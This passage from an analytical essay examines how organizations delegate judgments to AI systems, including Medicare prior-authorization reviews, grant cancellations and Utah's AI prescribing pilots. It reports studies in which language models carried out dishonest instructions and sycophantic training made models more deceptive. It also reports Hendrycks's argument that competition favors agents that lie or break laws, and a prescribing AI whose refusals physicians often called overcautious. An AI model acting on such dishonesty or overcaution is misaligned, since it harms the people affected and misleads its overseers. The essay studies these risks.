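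Doctors probably chose not to request some of the missing injections because they didn't want to do the paperwork. The companies earn nothing on those, so Medicare gets that saving without paying them for it. If a patient needed an injection and the doctor didn't request it, neither an appeal nor an audit of refusals would find that patient, because there was no refusal.

### Who makes the decision

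On May 12, 2026, GAO ruled that the notice launching the pilot was a "rule" and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before starting the pilot. The health department had said that the notice was only guidance and did not change Medicare's coverage requirements. GAO answered that changing who decides can change the outcome even if the criteria stay the same. The regional contractors still formally approve or deny each claim, but GAO found that the companies' determinations bind them, so the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies.

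GAO assessed what the notice could do before anyone knew the results. It did not decide whether any refusal had been wrong. The ruling mattered because Congress can vote to cancel a rule under a special procedure. Senators tried that in July and failed on party lines, as Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*. Hanson gives the vote as 46 to 50. A month earlier, a Republican-led House committee had approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for the pilot, but the bill stalled. The temporary funding law that Congress passed instead expires on December 11, so the pilot's opponents will have another chance with the next spending bill.

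It is less clear how much authority has gone to AI. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* reports that each company runs its own algorithm, and that CMS and Humata would not explain the logic of Humata's. Two patients with the same records could therefore get different answers in Texas and Oklahoma. When Think Global Health asked the companies about refusals, Humata and the Texas company, Cohere Health, referred it to CMS. Automatic approvals would meet the forecast's standard for delegation. Whether refusals meet it depends on how often the clinicians disagree with the software, and there are no public figures on that.

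### Humanities grants and an undefined term

In 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research, museums and documentaries, ended over 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Staff of DOGE, which also built the tool for reviewing veterans' contracts, had asked ChatGPT whether grants related to "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) without defining the term.

The staff didn't define "DEI" or say how closely a grant had to be related to it, so they left both judgments to the model. Suppose a library has a grant to digitize the letters of a Black newspaper editor. Whether the grant relates to DEI depends on whether the term covers any work about a minority or only hiring preferences and staff training. A history of medieval monasteries with one chapter on nuns might count or not, depending on whether one chapter is enough.

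They also made a value judgment sound like a question of fact. Someone has to defend the political choice to stop government funding for a project, but it seems that a reader could simply check whether the project's description relates to DEI.

The gain was mostly time. If reading a grant file takes 20 minutes, one person would need almost 12 weeks to read the files of the 1,400 cancelled grants, and longer to read those of the surviving grants as well. Writing a definition would have taken very little of the time saved. The staff could also have run the same descriptions with a narrow definition and a broad one and counted how many answers changed, which would have shown them how much of the decision they were handing over.

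Scholars and their organizations sued, and the court ruled on May 7, 2026. Responsibility for the model's answers matters in a case like this, and it seems easy to assign, because DOGE's staff picked the question, left out the definition and chose to use the reply. If officials could disown an answer they had asked for, they would have a reason to keep their questions vague.

### Meta's product reviews

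Meta checks new features for risks such as privacy violations and harm to children before it releases them. Product teams used to need approval from human reviewers, but in May 2025 NPR reported from internal documents that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and usually get an immediate decision, with requirements to meet before launch.

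Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated ones. This is compatible with the 90% figure, since most changes to an app are probably minor. But a person or a machine still has to decide which changes are low-risk, and that decision is now the value judgment. Suppose Meta reviews 10,000 changes a year and automates 9,000 of those reviews. If 1% of the 9,000 changes are riskier than they look, 90 risky changes reach users without human review.

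The questionnaire makes this more likely, because the people who fill it in want to launch their product. Even without lying, a team that has learned which answers lead to an immediate decision will tend to describe its work in those terms, another example of Goodhart's law.

Automating risk checks lets Meta launch features faster with fewer reviewers. In October 2025 it cut jobs in its risk organization, telling staff that automated controls had reduced the need for them. Users bear most of the harm from a bad feature, though Meta bears some, since regulators have fined it heavily over privacy. Of the four delegations, this one is the hardest for affected people to contest. A Medicare patient at least gets a letter, but someone harmed by a new feature can't tell whether a person reviewed it.

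### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association runs private hearings that businesses use instead of going to court. In November 2025 it began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. Both sides must agree to use it. The system analyzes the documents and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft before issuing the award.

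Machine arbitration looks like a counterexample to the idea that machines judge the powerless first. Its users are companies that can afford lawyers and could have had a human arbitrator. They chose the machine, which suggests they expected to benefit.

Suppose two companies disagree about a $50,000 invoice. A human arbitrator would cost each of them $10,000, and an AI arbitrator would cost each $6,000. If the AI gets the case wrong, $50,000 goes to the wrong company. But if each company thinks a mistake is as likely to help it as to hurt it, the risk of mistakes costs neither of them anything on average, and both save $4,000. A Medicare patient can't reason this way, because a wrong refusal always hurts the patient, and the savings go to Medicare and the company running the review.

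The bargain would be worse for one side if the arbitrator's mistakes tended to favor the other. An arbitrator that works only from documents may favor the company with better records, which is likely to be the larger one. A small subcontractor might therefore be wise to refuse the arbitration, as these rules allow.

If the human arbitrators rewrite many of the drafts, the machine is only helping with research and the arbitrators still make the judgment. It is similarly uncertain whether the machine or the clinicians make the judgment in WISeR. The next section looks at how well people in this position check a machine's work.

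### Which explanations fit

These scores use the same scale as the forecast. For the grants they assume that staff mostly followed ChatGPT's answers.

| Delegation | High volume | Rule or record | Harm falls on others | Hard to contest | Needs defending | Factual wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISeR reviews | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Meta's risk reviews | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
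| Humanities grants | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| AI arbitrator | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

WISeR, the Medicare review program, scores one point higher than medical necessity did in the forecast because its payment rule puts even less of the harm on the company. WISeR and Meta's risk reviews fit the forecast well, but grant cancellations and arbitration don't. The grant cancellations had no agreed rule behind them, and the administration was openly hostile to DEI, so it had little need to present them as the result of a neutral procedure. Arbitration has few cases, and the people who choose the machine are the ones harmed by its mistakes.

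The forecast still fails if we drop volume, existing rules and factual wording, the features that language models make less important. The grants would then score 3 out of 6 and the arbitrator 2. The forecast seems to have given too little weight to how easy it is to start delegating, since DOGE's staff needed only a chatbot and a question.

That favors savings of money or time as the explanation, since in all four cases someone expected to decide faster or more cheaply. WISeR complicates this because hardly anyone had been reviewing these claims, so the software had few reviewers to replace. Cheap review made it worthwhile to judge treatments that Medicare used to pay for without checking, much as credit scoring made small loans worth considering. Delegating such judgments can increase an agency's spending on review and still save money overall, if the refusals save enough.

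Porter's explanation, distrust, fits only WISeR, the Medicare reviews, and there a different group is distrusted. The officials Porter described adopted numbers because outsiders distrusted them, whereas CMS set up its reviews because it distrusted some doctors. Porter also said that doctors had kept their freedom to decide until recently, so the same process may be reaching them late.

Ease of checking is a poor predictor of which judgments were delegated in these cases. Neprash's team couldn't tell whether the missing care was needed, nobody can look up the correct answer to an undefined question, and a risky feature may take years to do visible damage. Catalini and colleagues would reply that organizations delegate such hard-to-check judgments when they don't bear the losses. The WISeR companies and DOGE don't bear them, but Meta bears some of them.

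A group's power did not determine how early it was subjected to machine review, but it does seem to have affected the terms. Older Americans vote in large numbers and have senators fighting for them, yet they got machine review in the same period as construction companies. The construction companies could refuse it. Medicare patients got a clinician's review and a right of appeal, though their doctors could choose only between review before treatment and review after it. Scholars had to sue, and Meta's users got no such protections. Four cases can't establish this pattern, but it agrees with the older record, in which influence affected how long a bad formula lasted more than who was subjected to one.

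These cases don't test the predicted order of delegation, because they are all delegations that happened, and the forecast also covers judgments that organizations keep for themselves. A proper test would need a list of decisions drawn up in advance, including ones like parole and sentencing, and someone to check each one every year.

The test also covers only cases that became public. CMS's letters to the WISeR companies came out because EFF sued. The scholars had organizations that could take the government to court, somebody leaked Meta's plans, and the arbitration association advertised its own product. Delegations that hurt people who can sue, or that make a good story, are bound to be overrepresented. A county office that started pasting hardship appeals into a chatbot would probably not appear in any of these sources, and if California's first count of the state's high-risk systems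 is a guide, the state might not know about it either.

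## What human reviewers do after the machine has judged

Under WISeR, a clinician must review every refusal, and many laws require a similar human step before a machine's decision takes effect. The step keeps the judgment with a person only if that person sometimes reaches a different answer from the machine's and can act on it. That depends on how much time reviewers have, what they see, what consequences they face for disagreeing, and which mistakes other people blame them for.

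### Minutes per case at the benefits office

In the earlier example, checking each hardship appeal cost $40, and the checks caught half of the machine's mistakes. If a caseworker's time costs $40 an hour, reviewers can spend an hour on each appeal, or 10,000 hours a year in total. The office would need more than six reviewers working 1,600 hours each.

Suppose one reviewer handles 10,000 appeals a year. She has 96,000 minutes, or 9.6 minutes per appeal, and it takes her 8 minutes to read the letter and the file. She can agree with the machine by clicking a button, but to disagree she has to write out her reasons and get a supervisor's signature, which takes 30 minutes. After reading every file she has 16,000 minutes left, enough to overturn 533 decisions. The machine makes 1,500 mistakes a year, so even if she spotted them all, she would have to let 967 stand. If disagreeing took 10 minutes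 instead, she would have time to correct every one.

She also needs information that the machine didn't use or didn't pass on. If her screen shows only a summary and a recommended refusal, she has to phone the applicant to learn more, but she has only 1.6 minutes to spare.

Fear of blame can discourage her from disagreeing with the machine even when she has the time. If she wrongly overturns a refusal, an auditor may find the payment and ask why she overruled the system. If she lets a wrong refusal stand, she has only followed the machine's recommendation. Suppose she expects four times as much blame for the first mistake as for the second. By the same arithmetic as the parole board's cut-off, she minimizes her expected blame by overturning a refusal only when she is more than 80% sure it is wrong. She would therefore sign some refusals that she thinks are probably wrong.

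### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The company's software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis. It sent the mismatches to the doctors, who could refuse them in batches without opening the patients' files.

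That is about 100 hours of work. At the same speed, one person could sign all the benefits office's 10,000 appeals in 3 hours and 20 minutes. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine claims and did not deny anyone care, because the patients had already had their treatment. But patients could still get the bill. The software was a simple matching program, so this kind of review is older than the AI systems insurers use now.

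### How well reviewers correct machines

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to overrule the machine, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

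Green then compared these hopes with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies expect. Many reviewers defer too much. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Other reviewers disagree in the wrong cases, because people are bad at telling which of a machine's answers are mistaken.

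American judges regularly overrule risk scores. In several places, they often jailed defendants whose scores qualified them for release, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Fear of blame may explain part of this, since a judge may end up in the news if someone they released commits a crime.

Green counts these overrides as harmful, but that depends partly on a value judgment. A judge who jails more people than the score recommends may be predicting badly, or may consider a missed court date more serious than the designers did. The law lets the judge decide how serious it is. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a reviewer was right to disagree, though this doesn't excuse treating Black and white defendants with equal scores differently.

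Allegheny County provides some evidence that reviewers can do well. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a period when a software fault gave the county's child welfare staff some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They could look up a family's records and had heard the details of the call, so they could check the score against that information. The benefits office's reviewer would have much less information to check against.

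### Utah reduces review by schedule

Utah is testing AI prescribing under temporary exemptions from state rules and plans to reduce physicians' review in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health may use AI to write first prescriptions for acne, from $4.99 a month. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the system covers adults whose acne isn't severe and can choose only from preapproved treatments for the skin. Two other companies, Legion and Doctronic, use AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has written.

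| Pilot | Review before the prescription | Review afterwards | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla (acne) | First 100 patients | Daily, up to 500 patients | Weekly sample |
| Legion (psychiatric renewals) | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly sample |
| Doctronic (general renewals) | All requests in the first stage | 10% of cases | Random sample |

Legion can move on from its first stage only if physicians agree with the AI in more than 98% of cases, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. They can therefore object to at most 4 of the first 250. This threshold rewards careless review. If the AI makes 10 bad decisions in those 250 cases, a careful physician who objects to 8 of them would keep the pilot in its first stage, while a hurried one who objects to 3 would let it move on.

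Doctronic's results suggest that its reviewers were reading the cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on the first five months, using figures from the company's own physicians. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The rest went to a second physician, and at least one of the two agreed in 97% of cases, which would still be below Legion's target.

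According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, state officials told the medical licensing board that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If physicians reading the same file disagree in several cases out of a hundred, a pilot can exceed 98% agreement only when its cases are easier or its reviewers defer to the AI. Legion's cases may well be easier, since it handles a narrow group of drugs and passes risky patients to a clinician. The state has begun an independent evaluation of Doctronic, which should help distinguish easier cases from deference if its reviewers don't see the AI's answer first.

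Doctronic's AI declined to renew some prescriptions for clinical reasons, and physicians called 31% of those refusals overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, the company's co-chief executive, said it could "tune the system" to approve more. Tuning trades the risk of delaying a harmless renewal against the risk of approving a dangerous one. At first, a physician weighs those risks in each case. In later stages, the setting determines the outcome of most cases, so whoever chooses it makes the value judgment that physicians made before.

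Nolla says clinicians agree with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. If they dispute 4%, a physician in the first stage can stop those prescriptions before they reach the patient. In the second stage, the patient may already have the cream when a physician objects. If the weekly sample in the third stage covers one prescription in ten, nobody will review 90% of the prescriptions a physician would dispute.

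For mild acne this may be a reasonable trade, because the treatments are fairly safe and some patients would otherwise wait months or go without. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm, so Nolla's share of the harm in the delegation inequality stays fairly high as review shrinks. WISeR's companies, by contrast, can profit from a wrong refusal.

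The pilots remain controversial. In April 2026 the medical licensing board called for Doctronic's immediate suspension, saying the board had learned of the pilot only after it started. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the state replied that the company must show consistent safety before physicians reduce their review. Doctronic was still in its first stage after seven months, so the schedule can at least hold a company back. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive only its own rules, and questioned whether Nolla's system also needs federal approval as a medical device.

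### Who feels responsible and who gets the blame

Some people would rather not make a moral choice. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments in which 5,639 people were asked to choose between a charity donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child and one that would buy vitamin A for seven children. Some could delegate the choice to an AI, and others to another participant. In the first experiment, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to a person. In the second, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

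The participants knew nothing about the AI's quality. The researchers had trained it on the choices of people who decided for themselves, so its judgments were much like another participant's. Yet in the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, compared with 4% of those who delegated to a person.

The second experiment tested whether people believe this because it is convenient. Participants who could delegate to the AI rated its moral ability at 2.81 out of 5 if the donation was real and 2.63 if it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a person rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. Participants were randomly assigned to groups, so having a real decision to hand over seems to have improved their opinion of the machine. The effect is small, and most people in every group kept the decision. But these participants gained only relief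 by delegating, while the manager of the benefits office could also save $180,000 a year.

The way people instruct a machine affects how much wrongdoing they ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so lying earned more. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. About 75% were honest when they had to give a machine explicit rules for what to report. When they could only set the machine's goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, no more than 16% asked for full honesty.

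People who set a goal never had to write down a lie. Similarly, an office could tell a language model to "minimize overpayments" without asking it to refuse people who qualify. Human employees might object to such an instruction if they saw its effects. In further tests, Köbis and colleagues found that language models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than people did. Explicit prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't stop it.

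Delegating a judgment may make people feel less responsible for it, but whoever signs off on the result often gets the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel light suggested that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts nevertheless stressed the operators' errors.

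The benefits office's reviewer is in a similar position, because her signature would be on all 967 mistakes that she had no time to correct. Green argues that oversight policies encourage this by letting agencies and vendors pass responsibility down to frontline staff.

Relief from responsibility can also be a benefit. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, starts from choices in which every option wrongs someone, as when a physician can save only one of two patients. People can persuade themselves that such a choice was easy, pass it to someone else, or make it and live with the guilt. Danaher argues that passing the choice to a machine can reduce the burden, while passing it to another person just moves it, and concludes that we should sometimes accept that nobody is responsible for the outcome. Danaher also warns that the design of some machines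 makes the burden heavier.

A caseworker who has money for only one of two desperate families might reasonably want relief from guilt over the choice. But the county can spare the caseworker that guilt and still compensate families it wrongly refuses. The choice itself also remains, and whoever sets the machine's weights makes it in advance, for families they will never meet.

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that people facing the gravest decisions are owed a decision made by a human, even if experts agree that the AI is right. A patient refused a life-saving treatment, for example, deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what is at stake. Susienka limits this to some high-stakes cases and wants the public to decide which ones. The limit makes human review feasible, since the benefits office could give an hour to each of the 500 appeals in which a family is about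 to lose its home. A reviewer who signs off in 1.2 seconds would not meet Susienka's standard, and would not get the relief Danaher describes either.

### What the law makes costlier

Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, including for decisions a contract requires. The article makes full automation costlier, but an organization can seemingly avoid the restriction by paying someone to sign off on the machine's decisions. European and British regulators have said that a token gesture or a rubber stamp doesn't count as human involvement, but to enforce this they would have to find out how the reviewers work.

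In December 2023 the EU's highest court made one such arrangement harder to use by ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after getting a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time, which would count as delegation by the forecast's standard.

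Under the SCHUFA judgment, a company that sells a score its customers follow mechanically needs a legal basis for the decision and may have to let people contest it. The judgment also makes a lender's record of overrides legally relevant. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how such a system used their data, which makes it harder for companies to keep their methods secret.

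In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR to let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. The Commission also proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Those duties include ensuring that overseers can override the system and know that people tend to trust machines too much.

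In April 2026, nine US states had laws regulating how health insurers use AI to refuse treatment, according to a count cited by Digital Health Insights. Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven laws from this year. Iowa's law lets AI do the first review but not serve as the only basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Georgia's law, which takes effect in January 2027, forbids AI refusals until a qualified person has done a review involving a clinician, as PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* reports.

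Such laws make refusals more expensive than approvals, but how much more depends on how long the clinician spends on each review. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, a ten-minute review adds $25 to a refusal and a 1.2-second review adds 5 cents. Even $25 would not discourage an insurer from refusing a $300 test. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) doesn't list a minimum time per case among the main requirements.

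Other rules could make careless review riskier. Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an automated review system at any time, and California requires insurers to periodically check their tools' accuracy. Iowa requires a written explanation of the criteria behind each denial, which takes some time to produce and gives the patient something specific to dispute.

The state laws also miss many people. KFF notes that most workers with employer insurance are in plans their employer funds itself, which federal law largely exempts from state insurance rules. The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws that it considers cumbersome. The Commerce Department was supposed to evaluate those laws by March 11, 2026, but Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that it had not published the result by mid-year.

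Before an agency adopts a system, Green would require it to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, show evidence that its reviewers improve the results, and get public approval. The benefits office could collect some of that evidence by having caseworkers decide 500 appeals without seeing the machine's verdict, while its reviewer decides the same appeals with the verdict visible, as usual. At $60 an appeal, the caseworkers' decisions would cost $30,000. If the reviewer agreed with the machine much more often than the caseworkers did, the verdict would probably be influencing her decisions. A county with 300 appeals a year could run a smaller trial, but it would struggle to tell a real difference from chance.

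## How buyers, users and rivals select among AI values

When reviewers rarely overturn a machine's decisions, the organization is in practice acting on the machine's priorities. A benefits office may end up giving documents more weight than plausible letters because the language model it bought does. An AI system's deployed values are the priorities it shows in use, which can come from its training, its settings or recent instructions. The values in common use depend partly on which systems buyers and users keep, and on what other organizations copy.

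### How a set of values spreads

Selection pressure is any process by which systems with some traits spread while systems with others disappear. Selection takes three steps: AI systems differ, organizations keep some and drop others, and somebody copies the ones they keep. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, takes these steps from evolutionary biology and points out that none of them requires genes. The copying can be inexact, as when a vendor offers its most popular configuration to the next customer or a county borrows its neighbor's instructions.

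An organization can select among AI values by choosing a different model, changing the settings and instructions of the one it has, or training it further on business results. The benefits office might switch vendors once a contract ends, but it can add "grant only with written proof" to the instructions in a minute. Further training takes more work and can have unintended effects. If the office trains its model on past appeals that closed quickly, the model may learn to refuse the people least likely to object.

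An experiment described by Ivey Business School shows why a company might use these levels. Joshua Foster, an economist at the school, told AI agents to maximize a firm's profits and asked them to choose among several wages, all of which the employees would accept. The instruction implied the lowest wage, but the agents chose to pay more, explaining that paying the minimum would be unethical. A firm that disliked this could look for another model or train this one to weigh profit more heavily. Foster warns that such training may also make a model more callous toward people in general.

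A simple formula shows how quickly a configuration spreads:

new share = old share × (its growth ÷ average growth)

Growth here is the number of users at the end of a period divided by the number at the start. Suppose 1,000 offices use one configuration and 1,000 use another. The first group stays the same size, while the second grows by 5% a quarter. After one quarter, the second configuration's share is 50% × 1.05/1.025, or 51.2%, where 1.025 is the average growth of the two groups. After five years, about 2,650 offices use it, and its share is 73%.

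A rare configuration with the same advantage would gain far fewer offices. If it started with 1% of offices, it would have under 3% after five years and would need more than 23 years to reach half. Small differences in efficiency can therefore take decades to change which values are common, unless a very large buyer gets involved or many offices copy each other at once.

The formula gives the same result whatever makes a configuration spread. If a configuration spreads because it is cheap, its values spread too, even if no buyer noticed them. Models differ in which homeless households they put first, so a discount on one model could change who gets housing in many cities, even if none of those cities preferred its priorities.

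### Traits that efficiency may favor

The incentives described so far suggest that offices would keep systems that rarely refuse, defer to the buyer, give uniform verdicts that are easy to quote, and apply rules literally. This is an inference, and testing it would require comparing the systems offices renewed with the ones they dropped.

When a system declines to decide a case or passes a doubtful one to a person, staff have to spend time on it. Suppose a benefits office is choosing between two systems that are identical except that one refers 400 doubtful appeals a year to caseworkers, at $60 each, or $24,000 in total. If the caseworkers correct 50 mistakes the system would have made, they prevent $100,000 of harm. But if the office bears only a fifth of that harm and counts only its own losses, the referrals save it $20,000, which is less than they cost, so it would choose the system that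 refers none.

A profit-maximizing firm like Foster's would value software that defers to its managers, because they wouldn't have to argue with it. Uniform verdicts help an office defend its decisions, because it can show that it treated two similar applicants alike. The office can also put "no eviction notice supplied" in a letter more easily than an impression that a woman's account of caring for her mother is believable. Applying rules literally helps too, because an auditor can check whether the notice was in the file.

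If this is right, the same incentives would penalize systems that make exceptions, ask the applicant another question, admit that a case is close, or give weight to people outside the transaction. But some buyers will want these behaviors. A hospital might pay extra for a system that stops when it is unsure, because a bad dose would cost the hospital far more than a nurse's time. The four traits can also conflict, for example when a manager wants a result that the rules don't allow.

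Hendrycks notes that a product can spread among users by being useful or merely by appearing useful, and that people who reward a model for answers they believe are right will also reward it for repeating their mistaken beliefs. A caseworker choosing between two assistants may prefer the one that praises her drafts. Experiments have found that training models to win customers can make them more deceptive.

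Even honest feedback loses information on its way to the developer. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) traces how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric for a recommender system, then daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue in the market. By that stage, an hour talking to a friend and an hour of compulsive scrolling look the same. Edelman and colleagues propose giving AI systems a richer description of what people value and why, but acknowledge that this remedy is still mostly theoretical.

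### Whether fewer constraints win

Hendrycks's main argument is that competition favors AI systems with weak moral constraints. Some companies will tell their agents never to break the law, and less scrupulous ones will tell them only not to get caught. An agent with the weaker instruction has every option the other has, plus some illegal ones. It may use these only rarely, but it will do better when it does. Rivals then copy it or lose business. Hendrycks calls the resulting traits "selfish", meaning that they help a system spread at other people's expense, whether or not the system intends anything.

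Suppose a sales agent could earn its company an extra $10,000 on a deal by lying about a product, with a 5% chance that the company gets caught and pays a $50,000 fine. The expected fine is $2,500, so the lie gains the company $7,500 on average, which an agent that never lies gives up. If the fine were $250,000, the expected fine would be $12,500 and the lie would lose money on average. An agent that lies only when it is profitable would then behave the same as one that never lies, and honesty would cost the company nothing. So the financial disadvantage of an honest agent depends on how often misconduct is profitable, which laws and courts can change.

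Hendrycks also argues that competition has already eroded safety. Researchers could inspect the explicit rules in Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, but they gave up that transparency for the better performance of systems that learn by themselves. This is good evidence that developers will trade understanding for performance. It is weaker evidence about values, since nobody chose the newer systems for being less honest or less kind. The conclusion that the most influential AI agents will be selfish requires not only that constraints sometimes cost money, but also that competition is strong enough to overwhelm whatever developers, customers and governments do about it.

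### A constraint that undermines its own demand

The argument about options also assumes that other people behave the same way whichever agent they face. Ao and Wu (2026) drop that assumption in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*. In their model, a visible constraint is valuable because it changes how others respond, but the constraint may still disappear.

Picture two companies that agree to share research data. Each can cooperate by sending its real data or defect by sending junk. With the payoffs that Ao and Wu use as an illustration, a company earns:

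| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| It defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so two selfish companies get 1 each when they could have had 3. Ao and Wu assume that some people are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation for its own sake. If that is worth 3 extra points to them, they prefer cooperating with a cooperative partner (6) to cheating one (5), but they get 0 if they cooperate and the partner defects. If a fraction *q* of partners will cooperate, cooperating is worth 6*q* and defecting 5*q* + (1 − *q*), so they cooperate only when *q* is at least one half. Nobody can tell the two types apart, so if only 40% of the population are conditional cooperators, everyone defects and earns 1.

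Now everyone acts through an AI agent that the other side can identify. People can choose an unconstrained agent, which allows either action, or a "moral" agent, which can only cooperate. A conditional cooperator who meets someone with a moral agent cooperates too, knowing that the other side will cooperate, while a selfish person defects. If *x* is the share of conditional cooperators, a conditional cooperator who chooses the moral agent gets an average payoff of 6*x*, compared with 1 when everyone defects. Some of them will therefore choose it whenever *x* is above 1/6.

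When conditional cooperators make up 40% of the population (*x* = 40%), the model implies that 70% of them use the moral agent. Leaving aside the pleasure they take in cooperating, conditional cooperators now earn about 1.3 on average and selfish people about 2.1. Everyone gains, but selfish people gain more because they can cheat the moral agent's users. Ao and Wu assume that the higher-earning type slowly becomes more common. As conditional cooperators dwindle, the moral agent becomes less useful to those who remain. Once they have fallen to 1/6 of the population, or about 17%, nobody uses it and everyone is back to earning 1.

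The share of conditional cooperators stops declining at a different point when the technology is less reliable. If people can identify the other side's agent only 80% of the time, the moral agent is less useful and disappears sooner, which leaves the share at 20.8%. If the agent's constraint fails 10% of the time, its users occasionally get to defect, so they keep using it for longer and the share falls to 15.5%.

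The outcome can be much better when people are free to refuse to deal with each other. In one stable outcome, everyone uses the moral agent and turns away anyone who doesn't. Selfish people adopt it too, because otherwise they would have no partners. Everyone then earns 3, and the decline stops. Ao and Wu show that selfish people still earn more in other stable outcomes, so a right to refuse doesn't guarantee this result. Refusal also can't reverse the decline, because conditional cooperators don't earn more than selfish people in any stable outcome.

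No data support the model, and its slowest part, in which people's moral preferences follow their earnings, might take generations. It also describes parties who need each other. The construction companies that use the AI arbitrator can turn it down, but a family can't take its hardship appeal to a different benefits office and has nothing to offer in return for a fairer system. An office with a visible constraint gets none of the cooperation that makes such a constraint valuable in the model, so Hendrycks's simpler argument probably fits benefits offices better.

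### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Buyers can also select directly by refusing to buy a system whose constraints they dislike. In 2026 the US Defense Department did this to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused on February 26. On March 3 he formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered it removed within 180 days.

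The two sides disagree about whether a model is more dangerous with limits or without them. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. Anthropic said that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Better models might eventually remove the objection to weapons, but the objection to surveillance would remain because it is a value judgment about what a government may do to its citizens. Better models also wouldn't settle whether the seller or the buyer should make such judgments.

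The courts have split over the two designations. In August a federal judge in California struck down the one Hegseth made under a different law. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge called it "unlawful retaliation". The judge also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. But on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar its use in defense work.

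The majority wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to block functions the department considered authorized, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The dispute had begun over a contract term, which a user can break, but the judges were worried about limits in the model itself, which are much harder to get around.

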